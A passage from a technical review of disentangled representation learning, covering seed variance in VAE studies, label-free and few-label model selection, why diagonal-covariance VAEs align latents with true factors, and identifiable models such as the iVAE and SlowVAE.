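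These averages conceal large differences between data sets. The next table averages the published percentages over the six scores.

| Data set | Variance explained by the objective | By objective and strength |
|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% |

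The choice of objective mattered a great deal on SmallNORB. But no method was consistently best across data sets and scores, so someone with a new data set could not have known which to choose. The high figure for Scream-dSprites may be partly due to AnnealedVAE's poor performance on that data set.

The percentages also depend on the ranges tested. If the strengths had been closer together, strength would have explained less of the variance and the seed more. The ranges don't affect the finding that separation varies widely between runs with identical settings, which Peychev and colleagues had also reported in their smaller study.

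### Choosing a setting, or a run, without labels

Since the results vary so much, users need a way to choose among trained models. They could find good settings on a data set with labels, such as dSprites, and reuse them on other data sets. To test this, the team drew a seed, a metric and a data set at random and chose the method and regularization strength that scored highest. They then compared that choice, on a different seed, with a model picked at random from those already trained.

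The choice counted as a success if it scored at least as high as the alternative. The table gives the share of successes over 10,000 trials and the corresponding figures from the extended journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

| Where the chosen setting was tested | Original study | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
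| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

One random choice would beat another about half the time, so the result in the last row is hardly better than chance. The result in the first row is much better, but it requires labels for the data set in question. Good settings carried over reliably only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which show the same shapes. Even with a good setting, the user still has to work out which of its 50 runs went well.

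The team also tested whether models could be chosen without labels, using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the total correlation of the latents. Some of these quantities correlated with some separation scores on some data sets, but no pattern held throughout. The theorem makes this less surprising, since two models can fit the data equally well and differ completely in how they mix the factors.

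### Independent samples, correlated means

Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of latents sampled from the encoder, as intended. But they generally increased it for the encoder's means, which users normally read, most clearly in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. The team computed total correlation from a Gaussian fitted to each model's latents for 10,000 images.

Sampling noise can hide dependence between the latents' means. Suppose the encoder barely uses two latents, so their means have a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9. If sampling adds independent noise with variance 0.99 to each, the sampled latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.009. The total correlation of the samples is practically zero, but the total correlation of the means is 0.83 nats. A stronger penalty can make the samples look independent by adding noise, without making the means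 more independent.

DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly. DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the covariance of the samples, gave uncorrelated means on Shapes3D but not on dSprites. The measurement uses a fitted Gaussian, which captures only linear dependence, so a low value does not prove that the latents are independent.

### Labels needed for later tasks

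Researchers had often argued that separated latents would let a later model learn from fewer labelled examples. The team tested this by predicting the true factors from the latents, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They trained these predictors on 10 to 10,000 examples and defined efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000.

Models with higher separation scores were not reliably more efficient, but they gave more accurate predictions on the versions of dSprites and, to some extent, on Shapes3D. The higher accuracy may only mean that the scores partly measure how much information the latents hold, rather than how neatly they divide it.

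The efficiency ratio can favor a worse representation. One that allows 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 32% with 10,000 gets 0.94, whereas one that allows 60% and 90% gets only 0.67. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient for this reason. In a partial exception to the negative result, models with higher MIG or DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D did help boosted trees learn from 100 examples.

### What changed in the 2020 version

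*A Sober Look* added MPI3D, a data set of images of a real robot arm, which brought the total to 14,400 models on eight data sets. It also added the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a latent moves when other factors change while its own factor stays fixed. The main conclusions about seeds and model selection stayed the same.

The text repeats that the objective explains 37% of the variance and that objective and strength together explain 59%, but the percentages in its appendix average 43% and 64%. IRS accounts for most of the difference because it depends much more on the settings than the other scores do. Without it, the averages are 38% and 60%. IRS also agreed poorly with the other scores, so its stability across seeds is not good evidence that separation itself is stable.

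A longer analysis of the scores includes two models trained on Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally well separated. The FactorVAE has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the DIP-VAE-I has 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores rank the models in opposite order. Part of the reason settings fail to transfer between scores may be that the scores measure different properties.

The journal version is also less skeptical about practical benefits. The original paper had found no compelling evidence for them in earlier work. By 2020, Locatello and his co-authors could cite studies of fairness and abstract visual reasoning in which some kinds of separation helped. They suggest that tasks that depend on how the latents divide the information will benefit more than tasks that only require predicting the factors.

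### The limits of the experiment

Almost all the images were synthetic, with a few discrete factors that varied independently and uniformly. These conditions suit the methods, whose penalties assume independent factors, so it is hard to attribute their unreliability to difficult data. But the results are weak evidence of how much worse the methods might do on real photographs, or of how they would do on other kinds of data such as text.

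The fixed settings may have worsened the methods' results. The team tested each objective at only six strengths and did not extend a range when the results suggested that a value outside it might work better. They used one convolutional architecture and did not vary the number of latents, the optimiser or the batch size. Their batch size was 64, while earlier work had used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. However, Chen and colleagues had found that small batches did β-TCVAE little harm. The study's DIP-VAE-II also lacked the penalty on third-order moments that Kumar and colleagues had used on dSprites.

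The study had to hold the architecture fixed to compare objectives, so it did not test much of what makes up a model's inductive bias. The results show that changing the penalty does not reliably produce separation, but they leave open whether a different architecture could.

The later tasks were also simple, since they only required predicting the values of the factors. The study did not test whether separated latents are easier for people to interpret, the benefit that matters most to an auditor.

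### Ranking models by agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose models without labels. They built on Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why VAEs tend to align their latents with the factors. If that explanation is right, successful runs on the same data should find the same latents, apart from their order and sign, while unsuccessful runs should each mix the factors differently. A model whose latents match those of other runs is therefore more likely to have disentangled the factors.

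Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), trains several models with the same settings and different seeds, and compares each model with a number of the others. For every pair of latents, one from each model, it computes a similarity r between their responses to the same images, ignoring the sign. It then scores each informative latent by

(largest r)² / (sum of r over all latents in the other model),

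and averages over the informative latents of both models. A latent counts as informative if its KL term exceeds 0.01. The final score of a model is the median over its comparisons.

Suppose two models have two latents each. If each latent has a similarity of 1 with one latent in the other model and 0 with the remaining one, all the ratios are 1, and so is the score. If one model's latents are a 45-degree rotation of the other's, all the similarities are about 0.71, so each ratio is 0.5/1.41 and the score is 0.35.

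Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering the same six methods with six settings each, 50 seeds per setting and three data sets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, UDR tended to rank the settings in much the same order as four scores that use labels. On 3D Cars, where they lacked a full set of labels, they compared traversals by eye. The latents of a high-ranked model kept the same meaning across seed images, while the traversals of a low-ranked model were hard to interpret. The ranking also correlated well with performance on a fairness task and a reinforcement learning task.

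These results qualify the earlier finding that no label-free score worked, because *Challenging Common Assumptions* had tested only quantities computed from a single model. They don't contradict the theorem, because UDR depends on the VAE having a suitable inductive bias. Duan and colleagues warn that UDR's central assumption may fail for other kinds of models.

It can also fail for VAEs if their bias does not fit the data. When age and greyness of hair are strongly correlated, a penalty on total correlation favours latents for their sum and difference over latents for the factors themselves. If every run learned the same two mixtures, UDR would give them all a high score. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, UDR measures statistical identifiability, not the structural identifiability an auditor needs.

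Duan and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that there may be no single correct set of factors. One model might describe colour by hue and saturation, another by amounts of red, green and blue. Both descriptions may be equally valid, but a score based on labels penalises whichever one the labels don't use. This is a fair objection to treating one set of labels as the truth. However, a latent that mixes age and greyness is still a problem if the auditor wants to know what it encodes about age.

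The method also takes a lot of compute, since a single ranking requires many trained models. According to *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, users normally compare between 5 and 50 per setting. The method is nevertheless still in use. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) calls unsupervised selection "notoriously difficult" and chooses its settings with a version of UDR that computes the MCC between every pair of runs for each setting and takes the median.

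### Selecting models with 100 labels

The other main reply is to allow some labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that researchers who choose a model by looking at its traversals are already supplying supervision without recording it. They asked how many explicit labels would be enough.

They trained β-VAEs, β-TCVAEs, FactorVAEs and DIP-VAE-Is without labels, then used 100 or 1,000 labelled images to select among them. One hundred images are about 0.01% of dSprites and about 0.5% of Cars3D. In the selection experiment, which involved 23,040 models on four data sets, they compared each model's score on the labelled images with its scores on 10,000 test images.

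With 100 labels, MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the models much as most of the test scores did, but not as Modularity did. SAP was less reliable because computing it requires training a classifier for each factor. One factor in Cars3D has 183 possible values, so 100 examples cannot include one of each. SAP improved considerably with 1,000 labels.

The labels did not need to be accurate or complete:

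| Change to the labels | Effect on selection |
|---|---|
| At most five values per factor | No apparent harm, and SAP improved |
| A 10% chance that any label is random | Slight loss |
| Only two of the factors labelled | Larger loss, but still a high correlation with the test scores |

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely. They also found that 100 labels were more useful during training, in an added term of the objective that ties the latents to the labelled factors, than for choosing the best of several models trained without labels. Training with the labels gave better separation scores and better performance on later tasks.

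This is stronger evidence for a practical remedy than the UDR results, because the labels give direct information about the true factors. But the remedy requires people who can recognise the factors in the data, and the paper acknowledges that this is not possible for some kinds of data. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello later proposed a weakly supervised setting that has a proof of identifiability and does not require anyone to observe the factors.

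When the rank correlation is high, an auditor can use a few labels to select the better models in a group, but even the best model may still mix some factors. The result with two labelled factors comes from benchmarks where models that separate one pair of factors well tend to separate the others too. An auditor cannot assume this of a new data set, and labels for two factors would not reveal a third factor that shares a latent with one of them.

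## 2018 to 2024: why VAEs often line up with the factors all the same

According to the impossibility theorem, unlabelled data cannot determine which latent axes are the true ones, and a Gaussian prior doesn't help. Yet in trained VAEs, individual latents often follow single factors, though not reliably. Rolínek and colleagues traced this to the encoder adding noise to each latent independently, a restriction Kingma and Welling had adopted for simplicity.

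### How a diagonal covariance breaks the symmetry

Suppose the encoder could output any Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and a full covariance matrix S. For k latents, the KL term would be

½ (‖μ‖² + tr S − ln det S − k),

where tr S is the sum of the variances. Rotating the latents by a matrix R changes the mean to Rμ and the covariance to RSRᵀ, but leaves ‖μ‖², tr S and det S as they were. The reconstruction term stays the same too, as in the rotated face model. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proved that this symmetry also holds for the β-VAE, whatever the value of β.

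A standard encoder can only output diagonal covariances. If two latents have noise variances of 0.04 and 0.36, a 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of magnitude 0.16. A diagonal encoder cannot represent that covariance and has to use a worse approximation, so the ELBO falls even though the model assigns the same probability to the data. If the two variances are equal, rotation leaves the covariance matrix unchanged and the ELBO stays the same.

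### The cheapest axes for a linear decoder

A linear decoder shows which axes the diagonal restriction favours. Suppose the decoder multiplies the latents by a matrix M and its output distribution has variance s². Column cⱼ of M is the change in the output when latent j rises by 1.

Encoder noise with variance σⱼ² in latent j moves the output by an average squared distance of ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ². The noise is independent across latents, so these contributions add up. The KL term contains −½ ln σⱼ² for each latent, which penalises precision. (Its other noise term, ½σⱼ², is negligible when the noise is small.) The noise in latent j therefore costs

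‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ²/(2s²) − ½ ln σⱼ².

This cost is lowest at σⱼ² = s²/‖cⱼ‖², so a latent with a strong effect on the output gets little noise. Substituting this value gives ½ + ½ ln ‖cⱼ‖² − ½ ln s². Only the middle term depends on the choice of axes, so the cost that remains is

½ Σ ln ‖cⱼ‖².

Hadamard's inequality states that the product of the column lengths of a square matrix M is at least |det M|. If the determinant isn't zero, the two are equal only when the columns are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). |det M| is the volume of a box whose edges are the columns, and a slanted box has a larger product of edge lengths than an upright box of the same volume. Rotating the latents doesn't change the volume, so the product is smallest when the rotation makes the columns orthogonal.

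For example, the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) have squared lengths of 4 and 1, with a product of 4. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives the columns (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), whose squared lengths are both 2.5, with a product of 6.25. The rotated model's loss is ½ ln(6.25/4) = 0.22 nats higher per image, although both models can generate the same images.

Rolínek and colleagues extend this argument to nonlinear decoders by replacing M with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the latents. They hold the KL term fixed and minimise the logarithm of the error caused by the encoder's noise. At every minimum, the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at each data point. The logarithm isn't part of the training objective, but they prove the same result without it for each image separately.

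Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces orthogonal directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) point out in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that orthogonality alone does not make a VAE equivalent to PCA. They prove that, with a simplified objective, a linear VAE has the same axes as PCA, apart from order and sign. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each data point.

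This helps with disentanglement if the true factors change the pixels in orthogonal directions. In the face model, longer hair mainly changes pixels near the shoulders, while skin brightness mainly changes pixels on the face. The two changes barely overlap, so they are nearly orthogonal.

### Columns of equal length

If the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), every rotation keeps them orthogonal and of length 1. The product of their squared lengths is always 1, so the objective has the same value for every choice of axes.

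Rolínek and colleagues tested this with two independent factors, distributed uniformly over a square and mapped linearly to three observed numbers. They stretched one factor by different amounts and trained linear β-VAEs. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG but measures how well each latent predicts a factor.

| Ratio between the factors' scales | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
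| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

When the factors had equal scales, four restarts of the VAE produced four squares, each rotated differently. Linear ICA could have recovered the axes from the same data, because the factors are independent and not Gaussian. The VAE relies on differences in variance instead.

Image data can have the same problem. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position affect the pixels in similar ways, which may be why Peychev and colleagues found rotated position axes in some of their β-VAEs.

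### Active latents, unused latents and posterior collapse

The derivation assumed that the encoder's noise is small. In practice the noise is small for only some latents, and the rest carry almost no information. Rolínek and colleagues call this the polarised regime. An active latent has a noise variance far below 1. A passive latent has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image, and changing it does not affect the decoder's output. On all five data sets they tested, a KL formula that assumes this division came within 3% of the true KL term early in training and stayed there for at least 90% of the run.

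The linear case shows why some latents become passive. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026; first appeared in 2024 under another title) sets out the classical solution. If the data have variance λ along a column's direction, the column's best squared length is λ − s². When λ is less than s², the best column is zero, because the decoder's assumed noise already accounts for all the variation in that direction.

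Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect on training as multiplying s² by β. Suppose the data vary in three directions, with variances 4, 1 and 0.2, and s² = 0.1. At β = 1 the threshold is 0.1 and the model uses three latents. At β = 4 the threshold rises to 0.4 and the third latent becomes passive. At β = 50 the threshold is 5 and no latents are active.

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder returns the prior for every image. It can also occur if the decoder is flexible enough to model the data without using the latents. Allen explains that lowering β below 1 helps because the assumed noise eventually becomes too small to account for the variation in the data, so the latents have to encode some of that variation.

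Passive latents do no harm if the model has more latents than it needs. But if a latent is near 0 for every image, an auditor should not conclude that some factor always has its average value, because the latent may encode nothing.

### Diagonal and full covariances compared

If the diagonal restriction causes the alignment, removing it should make the alignment disappear. Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs with diagonal and full covariances, along with plain autoencoders, which have no encoder noise. They measured each decoder's distance to orthogonality, which is 0 when the latent axes match the Jacobian's orthogonal directions at every data point. The table gives the disentanglement score and then this distance.

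| Data | Diagonal covariance | Full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder (distance only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, linear map | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Square, nonlinear map | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.89 |
| dSprites | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.12 / 1.73 | 0.09 / 1.62 | 1.86 |

The full-covariance models lost most of the advantage, as the theory predicts. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with more orthogonal decoders tended to score higher on disentanglement.

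However, only the linear model came close to perfect orthogonality. On MNIST, the distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for a plain VAE with a diagonal covariance and 2.11 for a random decoder. Real networks therefore tend toward orthogonality, but often only weakly.

Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latents and five runs per setting. MIG and orthogonality broadly rose with β with diagonal covariances, but showed no clear trend with full covariances. On CelebA, the diagonal models' latents divided sharply into active and passive, and the active ones showed signs of orthogonality, while the full-covariance models showed neither pattern. Reconstructions were about equally good, so the diagonal restriction seems to have improved alignment without much loss of image quality.

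### Small changes to the data that destroy the alignment

VAEs' success on the benchmarks also depends on the images. Zietlow and colleagues suspected that in dSprites and Shapes3D the factors happen to match the directions of greatest local variation. To test this, they altered every image slightly, preserving the factors but adding some variation along other, mixed directions.

The leading VAE methods no longer disentangled the factors in the altered data sets, but permutation contrastive learning, a nonlinear ICA method that is not a VAE, performed the same as before.

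An invented example shows how a small change can have this effect. Suppose the decoder with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) gains a third output equal to 0.1 sin(20(z₁ + z₂)). This ripple has a variance of only 0.005, against a total of 5 for the other two outputs, but it is steep. Where it rises fastest, the third output changes at a rate of 2 with either latent, so the columns become (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). If the encoder's noise is small enough for the decoder to reproduce the ripple, the objective favours axes at those points that are about 35 degrees away from the original ones. Each latent then mixes z₁ and z₂ there, although z₁ and z₂ still generate all the data.

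Zietlow and colleagues designed their changes to make VAEs fail, so the experiment does not show how often VAEs would fail on natural images. Permutation contrastive learning also had an advantage, because it uses the order of observations in time as well. But the result is strong evidence that high scores on the original data sets depended on images that happened to match the VAE's bias. A good score on dSprites therefore gives little reason to expect alignment on new data.

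### What β and the prior contribute

Mathieu and colleagues proved that, for a Gaussian prior and encoder, raising β is equivalent to adding ½(β − 1) ln det S to the plain VAE objective, apart from a rescaling of the latents. Here S is the encoder's covariance. Maximising this term widens the encoder distributions, so they overlap more, but it does not align the latents with particular axes because rotation leaves det S unchanged. They acknowledged that β can still affect alignment indirectly if the encoder is diagonal.

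In their experiments on dSprites, raising β with the standard prior did not improve the FactorVAE score. Higgins and colleagues had reported a large gain on the same data, but they used a different score.

Changing the prior worked better. Giving the latents different prior variances raised scores at the same reconstruction loss, and learning the variances raised them further. With the same amount of noise, a latent with a wider prior can hold more distinguishable values, so it suits a factor that matters more for reconstruction. It also helped to replace the Gaussian prior with independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails and are not symmetric under rotation.

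These averages came from 100 networks per setting, and the scores varied widely between networks. A Student-t prior does not solve the underlying problem either, because the impossibility theorem covers any prior with independent latents.

### A unique solution can still be the wrong one

Kumar and Poole generalised the idea that restricting the encoder can single out one model. A transformation of the latents that leaves the prior and the data distribution unchanged still transforms the true posterior. If the encoder could represent the posterior exactly before the transformation but not afterwards, the ELBO must fall. For a Gaussian prior and a diagonal Gaussian posterior, every rotation that mixes the latents lowers the ELBO if all the posterior variances differ.

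The rotation used to prove the impossibility theorem for Gaussian latents therefore lowers a standard VAE's ELBO. This does not contradict the theorem, because the preference for one rotation over another comes from the VAE objective, not the data.

Kumar and Poole tested this by generating 4,000 two-dimensional observations from two Gaussian latents. They drew the mixing matrix at random and scaled its columns to lengths 2 and 1. With a diagonal covariance, runs with a higher ELBO converged on the same latents, apart from order and sign.

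But randomly drawn columns are rarely orthogonal, whereas the VAE favours orthogonal ones. Suppose the true columns are (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which also have lengths 2 and 1. In a linear model, the axes with the lowest loss are rotated about 19 degrees from the true ones. Every successful run would then return 0.94z₁ + 0.33z₂ as one of its latents, so the model would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

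Allen does not regard this as a failure of identification, because the data in this example are Gaussian and so contain no trace of the original columns. Only the data's orthogonal components can be recovered. Recovering them is a reasonable definition of success for a statistical model, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a latent is z₁, if z₁ is a real quantity such as head angle.

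Kumar and Poole also note that a unique best solution doesn't rule out the variation between seeds found in the study of 12,000 models. Training may not reach the best ELBO, the data are finite, and the scores may respond to changes that do not mix latents.

### The ELBO as a penalty on overlapping effects

*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) connected the VAE to independent mechanism analysis, a proposal to make nonlinear ICA solvable by restricting the mixing function. The proposal assumes that each latent influences the observations independently of how the others do, formalized as orthogonal columns in the mixing function's Jacobian.

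They analyse a VAE whose decoder noise is close to zero. Their first result is that the best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder and its own noise disappears. They then derive, for the best encoder,

ELBO ≈ ln p(x) − [Σ ln ‖cⱼ‖ − ln |det J|],

where the cⱼ are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J. The bracket is the penalty used in independent mechanism analysis. By Hadamard's inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only if the columns are orthogonal. For the 45-degree rotation in the earlier example, it equals ln 2.5 − ln 2 = 0.22 nats, the same extra cost as before.

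The gap between the ELBO and the log probability of the data is useful because it favors certain axes. In experiments on synthetic and image data, Reizinger and colleagues found that VAEs recovered the true factors when the Jacobian of the data-generating process had orthogonal columns. However, orthogonality excludes only some of the false solutions in nonlinear ICA, and Allen cites later work showing that it does not make the latents identifiable by itself.

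Allen also argues that the proof of the ELBO formula is invalid. One step relies on the claim that |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| is at most ‖a − b‖², but for a = 2 and b = 1 the left side is 3 and the right side is 1. Another step leaves out a cross term. Allen's third objection is that the proof drops a term for the decoder's curvature without justification. This objection is less clear-cut, because Reizinger and colleagues assume bounded second derivatives. The formula may still be correct even if the proof is not, and in the linear example it is accurate when the decoder noise is small.

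### Why alignment arises and why it is unreliable

Allen calls a model disentangled if the probability density of its noise-free outputs is a product of independent one-dimensional densities, each controlled by one latent. A smooth decoder has this property exactly when two conditions hold almost everywhere:

- The columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal.
- The length of each column depends only on its own latent.

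Suppose a decoder outputs an object's position, with one latent for its distance from the centre and another for its direction. The two latents move the object at right angles to each other, so the columns are orthogonal. But the same change in direction moves the object further when it is far from the centre, so the second condition fails. Most people would still say that each latent has a single meaning, so Allen's definition is stricter in this respect than the usual one.

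To explain why VAEs tend towards these conditions, Allen uses an exact formula for the best Gaussian encoder, which Kumar and Poole had derived approximately:

S⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) × average of [JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here d is the decoder, H contains its second derivatives, and the average runs over the encoder's distribution for image x. The matrix JᵀJ is diagonal when the columns of the Jacobian J are orthogonal. If the term with H is also diagonal at every point, the first condition follows exactly and the second follows approximately. A diagonal S is therefore consistent with a decoder that satisfies both.

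But the formula only concerns an average. Off-diagonal entries at one point can cancel those at another, and the two terms inside the bracket can cancel each other. The decoder is also under no pressure where the encoder places little probability. Allen suggests this is why disentanglement is inconsistent in practice.

The diagonal restriction is even weaker than this suggests. The formula fixes every entry of S⁻¹ only if the encoder can choose any covariance, and for a diagonal encoder it fixes only the diagonal entries. Non-orthogonal columns are still possible. They make part of the objective worse, as in the 45-degree example, but training may still produce them if other parts improve by more.

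On this account, a higher β widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure towards orthogonality covers more of the latent space. It also makes images blurrier, because the model assumes more noise. Allen therefore lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites. The resulting model separated the factors well and produced sharp reconstructions, whereas a constant β of 1 gave blurry images and a constant β of 0.001 gave poor separation.

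### The assumptions and real decoders

| Account | Main assumptions | Ordinary image VAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | Latents are either precise or unused, and the decoder is nearly linear over the range of the encoder's noise | The division into active and passive latents appears early in training, but a high β widens the noise |
| Kumar and Poole | Narrow encoder distributions, little curvature in the decoder, and the best covariance for each image | On MNIST, their approximation was close at low β and worsened as β rose |
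| Reizinger and colleagues | As many latents as outputs, a smooth invertible decoder, and almost no decoder noise | Models typically have far fewer latents than pixels |
| Allen | For separation, both terms in the bracket are diagonal at each point; for recovery, the true process also meets the two conditions | On CelebA, JᵀJ showed some diagonal structure among active latents, but the term with H showed less |

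The assumption about the true process matters most to an auditor and is the hardest to check. With dSprites, a researcher can change one factor at a time and measure whether its effect on the pixels is orthogonal to the effects of the other factors and differs from them in size. Researchers cannot run this test on unlabelled photographs of faces, because they do not know which pairs differ only in a single factor such as hair length.

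## 2019 to 2026: models with identifiability proofs, and the VAE as their control

From 2019 on, researchers modified or replaced the VAE so that they could prove their models recover the true factors. Each proof depends on an assumption or extra information that rules out mixtures of the factors. The plain VAE, which lacks this addition, became a common control in the experiments.

### A rotation that shows up in a second environment

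Take two independent Gaussian latents, z₁ and z₂, observed in several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2, so it depends on the environment.

| Environment | Variances of z₁ and z₂ | Covariance of w₁ and w₂ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
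| C | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

With data from A alone, the rotated latents pass every test of independence. In B they are clearly correlated, so a model that requires independence in both A and B rules them out. Rotating by any other angle θ gives a covariance of 1.5 sin 2θ in B, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only reorder the latents or flip their signs.

A second environment helps only if it changes the two latents differently from each other. Environment C raises both variances by the same factor, so adding it to A gives no more information about the axes than A alone.

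### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended this idea to nonlinear decoders. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) needs a second observation u for every data item x. It can be a class label, a time index, the previous item in a series or almost anything else that carries information about the latents. The prior depends on u:

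p(z|u) = ∏ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp[Tᵢ(zᵢ) λᵢ(u)] / Zᵢ(u).

This is an exponential family, a general form that includes the Gaussian. The sufficient statistic Tᵢ is a function of the latent, and λᵢ(u) is the statistic's weight for a given u. Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the total probability 1. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², T(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²). The full model allows several statistics per latent, and a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change needs two, z and z².

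The rest is an ordinary VAE. One network computes the prior's parameters from u, the encoder receives u along with x, and training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x,u) ‖ p(z|u)).

The guarantee rests on these conditions:

- Given u, the latents are independent and follow distributions of the form above.
- The decoder is one-to-one, so different latents never give the same noise-free output, and there are no more latents than observed numbers.
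- Any noise in the observations is independent of the latents.
- u changes the latents' distributions in enough different ways. With one statistic per latent, n latents need at least n + 1 values of u.

### Why the decoder drops out of the proof

The reasoning is simplest without noise and with one statistic per latent. Suppose two models, with latents z and z′, give the same distribution of x for every u.

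1. Each x corresponds to one value of z in one model and one value of z′ in the other. Its log density under the first model is Σ Tᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u), plus terms that depend only on x, plus terms that depend only on u. The terms in x include the decoder's Jacobian. The second model gives an expression of the same form, and the two must be equal.
2. Subtract the same equation for a reference value u₀. All the terms that depend only on x cancel, which leaves
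 Σ Tᵢ(zᵢ)[λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] = Σ T′ᵢ(z′ᵢ)[λ′ᵢ(u) − λ′ᵢ(u₀)] + a constant for each u.
3. Repeat this for n other values of u. The result is n linear equations in the n unknowns Tᵢ(zᵢ). If the matrix of differences λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀) is invertible, the solution is T(z) = A T′(z′) + c, for some matrix A and vector c.

Step 2 eliminates both decoders, however nonlinear they are, because they do not depend on u. This leaves a linear relation between the statistics.

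With two latents, the argument needs three environments. If their variances are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), the differences from the first environment are (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375), which form an invertible matrix. If the third environment had variances (9, 1) instead, the differences would be (0.375, 0) and (0.444, 0), and the equations would not constrain z₂. Two environments were enough in the linear example because it allowed only rotations.

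### The symmetries that remain

The matrix A can still mix the latents. If only the means of the Gaussians change with u, the statistic is T(z) = z, and the relation becomes z = Az′ + c. Each recovered latent may then be a weighted sum of the true ones. Khemakhem and colleagues write that excluding such families often reduces A to a reordering.

An example with changing variances shows why. With T(z) = z², the relation for the first of two latents is z₁² = a z′₁² + b z′₂². Neither a nor b can be negative, and the constant term must be zero because both sides have a minimum of 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would be zero only at z′ = (0, 0). But the left side is zero at every point on the line z₁ = 0. A line cannot correspond one-to-one to a single point, so either a or b is zero, and z₁² depends on only one latent.

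That is close to what an auditor needs, although the relation determines only the square of each latent, not its sign. In a simulation with a known true model, Khemakhem and colleagues found that the iVAE closely approximated the true joint distribution of data and latents, while a non-identifiable baseline did not.

Mita, Filippone and Michiardi (2020), in *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations*, kept the theory and changed how the model learns its prior. A second VAE encodes u into latents and reconstructs it from them, and its encoder serves as the main model's prior p(z|u). They report better separation than earlier methods in most of their experiments on four data sets. They also point out that the iVAE is hard to use in practice because it needs u for every item, during training and afterwards. Their semi-supervised version needs u for only some items.

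### Pairs of images and sparse changes over time

Two images can reveal the axes even without factor labels. Mita and colleagues describe three forms of weak supervision: labels for some factors, pairs or groups of items that match in some factors, and rankings of pairs. Locatello and co-authors studied matched pairs in 2020.

Suppose two face images differ only in hair length, by one standard deviation. In the ideal face model, the latents change by (0, 0, 1). In the rotated model they change by (0.61, −0.61, 0.50), so all three latents move although only one factor did. A training objective that rewards each pair for sharing as many latent values as possible therefore favours the ideal model. But if head angle and brightness always changed together, a rotation of those two latents would still change only those two, so the objective could not rule it out. For any two factors, the data must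 therefore include some pairs in which one changes and the other does not.

Video provides pairs without manual matching. SlowVAE, which Klindt and co-authors proposed in 2020, assumes that changes over time are sparse, meaning that few factors change much from one moment to the next. If z₁ rises by 1 and z₂ stays the same, the 45-degree rotation turns the change (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squared changes is 1 in both cases, so a Gaussian model of the changes cannot distinguish the original from the rotated version. The sum of absolute changes rises from 1 to 1.41, so a Laplace model, which penalises absolute changes, gives the original axes a higher likelihood.

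If the changes are not sparse, the same penalty can favour the wrong axes. For example, a car driving towards the camera changes in size and vertical position together. If each changes by 1, the sum of absolute values is 2 on the true axes and 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees.

### Mixture priors without side information

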